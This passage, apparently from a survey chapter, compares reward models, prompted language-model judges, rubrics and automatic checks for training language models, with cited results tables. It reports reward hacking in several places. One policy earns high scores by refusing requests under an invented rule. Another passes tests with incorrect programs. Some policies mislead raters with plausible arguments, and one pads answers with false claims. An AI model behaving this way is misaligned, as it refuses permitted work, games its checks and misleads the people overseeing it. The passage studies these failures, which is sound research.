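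Distance alone is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training early. The reward model's score can't show when to stop either, because it usually keeps rising after the true score has begun to fall. Developers have to measure quality independently, with human judgments or a scorer that wasn't used in training, and they should budget for the labels this requires. Where human raters are the weak point, as in Wen and colleagues' study, they need more time, reference answers or tools that the study's labelers didn't have. A more specific fix, such as the small correction that prevented a late collapse in Asghari and colleagues' online training, can also keep a policy improving for longer.

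### A scorer that developers can test and policies can query without limit

A reward model can score any number of answers with very little compute, which helps both the developer and the policy. A policy can use a million queries to find a weakness, and a frozen reward model will make the same mistake every time. A human rater who sees the same trick in 50 answers may start to notice it. Cursor's engineers noticed their agent's broken tool calls and changed the reward, although by then the agent had been learning from real users' work.

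Because querying a reward model takes little compute, developers can also search it for weaknesses before the policy reaches any user. They can test a finished DPO policy too, but its implicit reward is tied to the policy, so repairing the reward means training the policy again. With an explicit reward model, they can correct the reward first and then use it to train several policies. With live human reward, they can't test in advance this way, because the people who supply the reward are also the ones who see the bad outputs.

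How useful this is depends on the test. The scorer in the example above made one mistake in 1,000, so it would have passed an accuracy check on ordinary responses, but it still ruined the policy. Forecasts like those of Wang and colleagues go out of date as training proceeds. Training a draft policy and examining what it has learned comes closer to real use, which is possible only because the reward model can score the draft's outputs without involving users.

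Even that rehearsal depends on someone recognizing the bad outputs. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had found deliberately planted flaws in another model's programs almost perfectly, but did little better than chance on the errors that their own training had produced. A separate reward model gives developers a chance before release to find and correct mistakes that a careful reader can see. It has no such advantage over a direct loss trained on the same labels when the mistakes persuade the reader, because both learn from the reader's wrong judgments.

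## Language-model judges, rubrics and automatic checks as substitutes

Developers can build the scorer between people and the policy without training it on human ratings. They can prompt an existing language model to judge outputs, write down what a good answer contains, or run a program that checks the answer. All three still put a scorer between people and the policy, so they also avoid the delays of live human reward. People supply instructions, criteria or correct answers instead of thousands of comparisons.

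### Prompted judges

A prompted judge is a language model given judging instructions, a user's request and one or more responses. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt with instructions to consider qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, explain the judgment briefly and end with a verdict of A, B or a tie. The prompt also includes instructions to ignore the order and length of the responses, two common sources of bias.

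A judge's output can become a reward in several ways. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges score each response from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. If a judge gives a summary a 6 with 20% probability, a 7 with 50% and an 8 with 30%, the reward is 7.1. In another version, the judge compared responses in pairs, and a response's reward was the share of the policy's other responses to the same prompt that it beat. With eight responses, this takes at least 28 comparisons instead of eight scores. Training with this version took about six times as long.

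People write instructions for a language-model judge but don't have to label any outputs. The judge still relies on earlier human labels, because its developers trained it on human writing and usually on human preferences too.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with conventional reward models for training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on 3,000 math problems. The scorers were not given the correct answers. The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five math competitions.

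| Source of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 36.0% |
| AceMath, a 7-billion-parameter reward model for math | 36.1% |
| Prompted Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 35.7% |
| Prompted Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 38.8% |
| Prompted Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 41.9% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters, trained further as a judge | 43.4% |

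The smallest judge, which started as the same model as the policy, did better than reward models more than four times as large, so size alone doesn't explain the result. A judge can work through a problem before it gives a score, while a standard reward model scores the solution in a single pass. The best judge also learned from 18,774 of the policy's own solutions. Another language model had marked them right or wrong, so this step needed no human labels either.

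The advantage was smaller on everyday requests. With the policy in its reasoning mode, training with the small Qwen3 judge gave a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 43.9%, against 43.0% with Skywork-Reward-V2. On creative writing, a different reward model did slightly better than the judge (15.8% against 14.7%). Other language models chose the winners in these tests, which may favor a policy trained with a language-model judge.

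A policy can also learn to exploit errors in its judge's scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges on about 164,000 examples it had scored. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, policies trained against them overoptimized in the usual way, earning near-perfect training rewards while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

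Gold scores kept rising with judges that reasoned before scoring, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy got its high scores with a trick, which the researchers found by reading its responses. It refused the user's request, cited an invented rule that banned exactly that request, marked the end of its response and added a note praising the refusal. The gold judge still gave these responses high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. GPT-4.1 also rewarded the trick, giving the policy 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

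A person would probably notice this trick immediately, but the trained policies in Wen and colleagues' study misled people with plausible arguments. Replacing human raters with a language-model judge may therefore exchange one set of weaknesses for another.

### Rubrics

A **rubric** is a list of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a language model check each criterion and compute the reward as

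$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *c_j* is 1 if the response meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w_j* is the criterion's weight. They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of a common mistake 0.9. A rubric for summarizing a Reddit post might require the summary to state the writer's problem (essential), say what advice the writer wants (important), mention the writer's age (optional) and invent nothing (a mistake to avoid). A summary that states the problem and invents nothing earns 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. If it also says what advice the writer wants, it earns 0.90.

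Human judgment enters through the text of the rubric and sometimes through a reference answer on which the rubric is based. For HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, physicians wrote the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 of its prompts with different rewards and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 23.9% |
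| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

In the rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, which generally worked better than the weighted sum. Model-written rubrics matched the physicians' only when the model had reference answers. The test somewhat favors rubrics, because HealthBench grades responses with the physicians' rubrics.

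Rubrics can require little human work. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run with 402 prompts and an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria per prompt, or about 3,000 criteria. The judge cost about $12. A rubric can score any number of responses, but only to the prompt it was written for, while a reward model can also score responses to other prompts. Rubrics therefore save less human work when the training prompts are numerous and varied, unless a language model writes the rubrics.

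*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests this fully automatic version against two trained reward models. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote checklists for 130,000 user requests and scored responses on each item. Small programs helped score items that were easy to check exactly. DPO then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on the higher- and lower-scoring responses. Higher is better in every column.

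| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27 billion parameters | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8 billion parameters | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Same 72-billion-parameter judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

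InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a response meets detailed instructions, and checklists did best on both. The Skywork reward model did better than checklists on the two benchmarks of general requests, so the paper's title is too broad. The judge was also much larger than the reward models. The clearest result is that the same judge did worse on every benchmark without the checklists, which suggests that breaking the judgment into parts helps. Checklists were a poor guide to safety, ranking 71.4% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly, compared with over 90% for both reward models.

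Rubrics can fail because the judge applies them badly or because they leave something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by having three stronger models check the training judge's decisions. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge for medical questions, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. A common error was crediting a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one. With a better judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

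The better judge did not fix the gaps in the rubrics. The three strong models preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than every way it could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should include. The policy therefore wrote longer responses with more claims, some of them false.

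Developers can update rubrics as such problems appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training by comparing responses, and reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. Updating rubrics this way resembles collecting fresh labels for a reward model.

### Automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check whether an output is correct. It might compare the final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or run code on test cases. The reward is usually 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, and training on it is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). People supply the answers or tests, but they don't need to compare outputs.

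If all eight of a policy's attempts at a problem are wrong, their relative scores are all zero and the policy learns nothing from them. A policy that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has an 8% chance of at least one success in eight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore describes the main difficulty as finding rare correct outputs (exploration) rather than noise in the reward.

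Aggarwal and colleagues also compared an automatic check with a trained reward model. On 3,000 problems with answers that are easy to check, the Qwen3 policy's average accuracy rose from 35.2% to 39.6% with the check and to 37.3% with Skywork-Reward-V2. Unlike the reward model, the check had the correct answers. On problems with more complicated answers, such as long formulas, accuracy was barely above the starting policy's, at 35.7% with the check and 36.0% with the reward model. A trained judge that could see the correct answers raised accuracy to 43.2% on the same problems.

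The rule-based check did badly on complicated answers because the same formula can be written in many forms, and the check often rejects a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. In another experiment in the study, a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained on problems with complicated answers. Its average score across several benchmarks rose from 13.3 to 16.3 with the rule-based check, but to 31.8 when gpt-oss-120b compared the answers. With a small model trained to compare answers, the score fell below its starting point, to 9.5, although that model matched human labels on 83% of a difficult test set.

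By contrast, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to errors in the reward. Both positions could be right, because a policy can exploit a mistake that a checker makes every time but not one it makes at random.

A policy can also pass a perfectly accurate check without learning the intended skill. Wen and colleagues' programming policy learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests. In a subtler case from Aggarwal and colleagues, a policy trained on multiple-choice questions scored 29.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, while one trained on questions with numerical answers scored 43.5%. The researchers suspect that the first policy learned to work backward from the options instead of solving the problems. The check accepted only correct answers, but it couldn't detect how the policy had reached them.

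### What developers combine

Developers often use several of these methods together. Tülu 3's developers trained the open model on preference pairs with DPO, a direct method, and also used RLVR, which relies on automatic checks. Liu, Yu and colleagues later reused those preference pairs to train their judges. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, relied on automatic checks for math and code. *Nemotron-Cascade* used a trained reward model, and OpenAI combined several reward signals for GPT-4o. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, citing 2026 reports from Microsoft and Xiaomi, notes that developers may want to reward style, consistency and length as well as correctness.

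The choice depends mostly on the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats automatic checks as a complement to human feedback, because they work only where a program can verify the output and usually measure one narrow kind of quality. For outputs that no program can verify, Liu, Yu and colleagues say that training with a reward model or a language-model judge is still the predominant approach.

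The boundary between a judge and a reward model is also becoming less clear. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a judge to apply rubrics, then uses it to train the policy. Several frontier models grade each response, and the judge is rewarded for matching their median grade. The judge is fitted to judgments, like a conventional reward model, but they come from other models.

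### Uses of a scorer outside policy training

Even developers who train with DPO have reasons to keep a separate scorer, such as filtering data. The checklist method used only the 40% of response pairs that differed most on at least one item, because the policy learns little from nearly equal responses. The researchers filtered pairs the same way for the reward models they tested.

Another is best-of-n sampling, where a conventional reward model is clearly faster. Liu, Yu and colleagues' best 8-billion-parameter judge wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per score, so choosing among 16 responses would take almost 16,000 tokens before the user received an answer. Automatic checks can seldom be used here, because users ask questions whose answers they don't already know.

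A separate scorer also makes it easier to combine several aims. When people compare responses, each person decides how much accuracy matters relative to brevity, and the label records only the final choice. If each aim has its own score, a developer can change the weights without collecting new labels. In early runs of the checklist method, policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly, and gave it the highest possible weight.

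Finally, a scorer can monitor quality during training if the policy isn't being trained on its scores. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, that judge's scores rose until at or near the end of training, while the stronger models' scores peaked midway. They also found a way to detect the peak without another scorer. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses became when they removed the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, this measure tracked the stronger models' scores with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 training steps of theirs.
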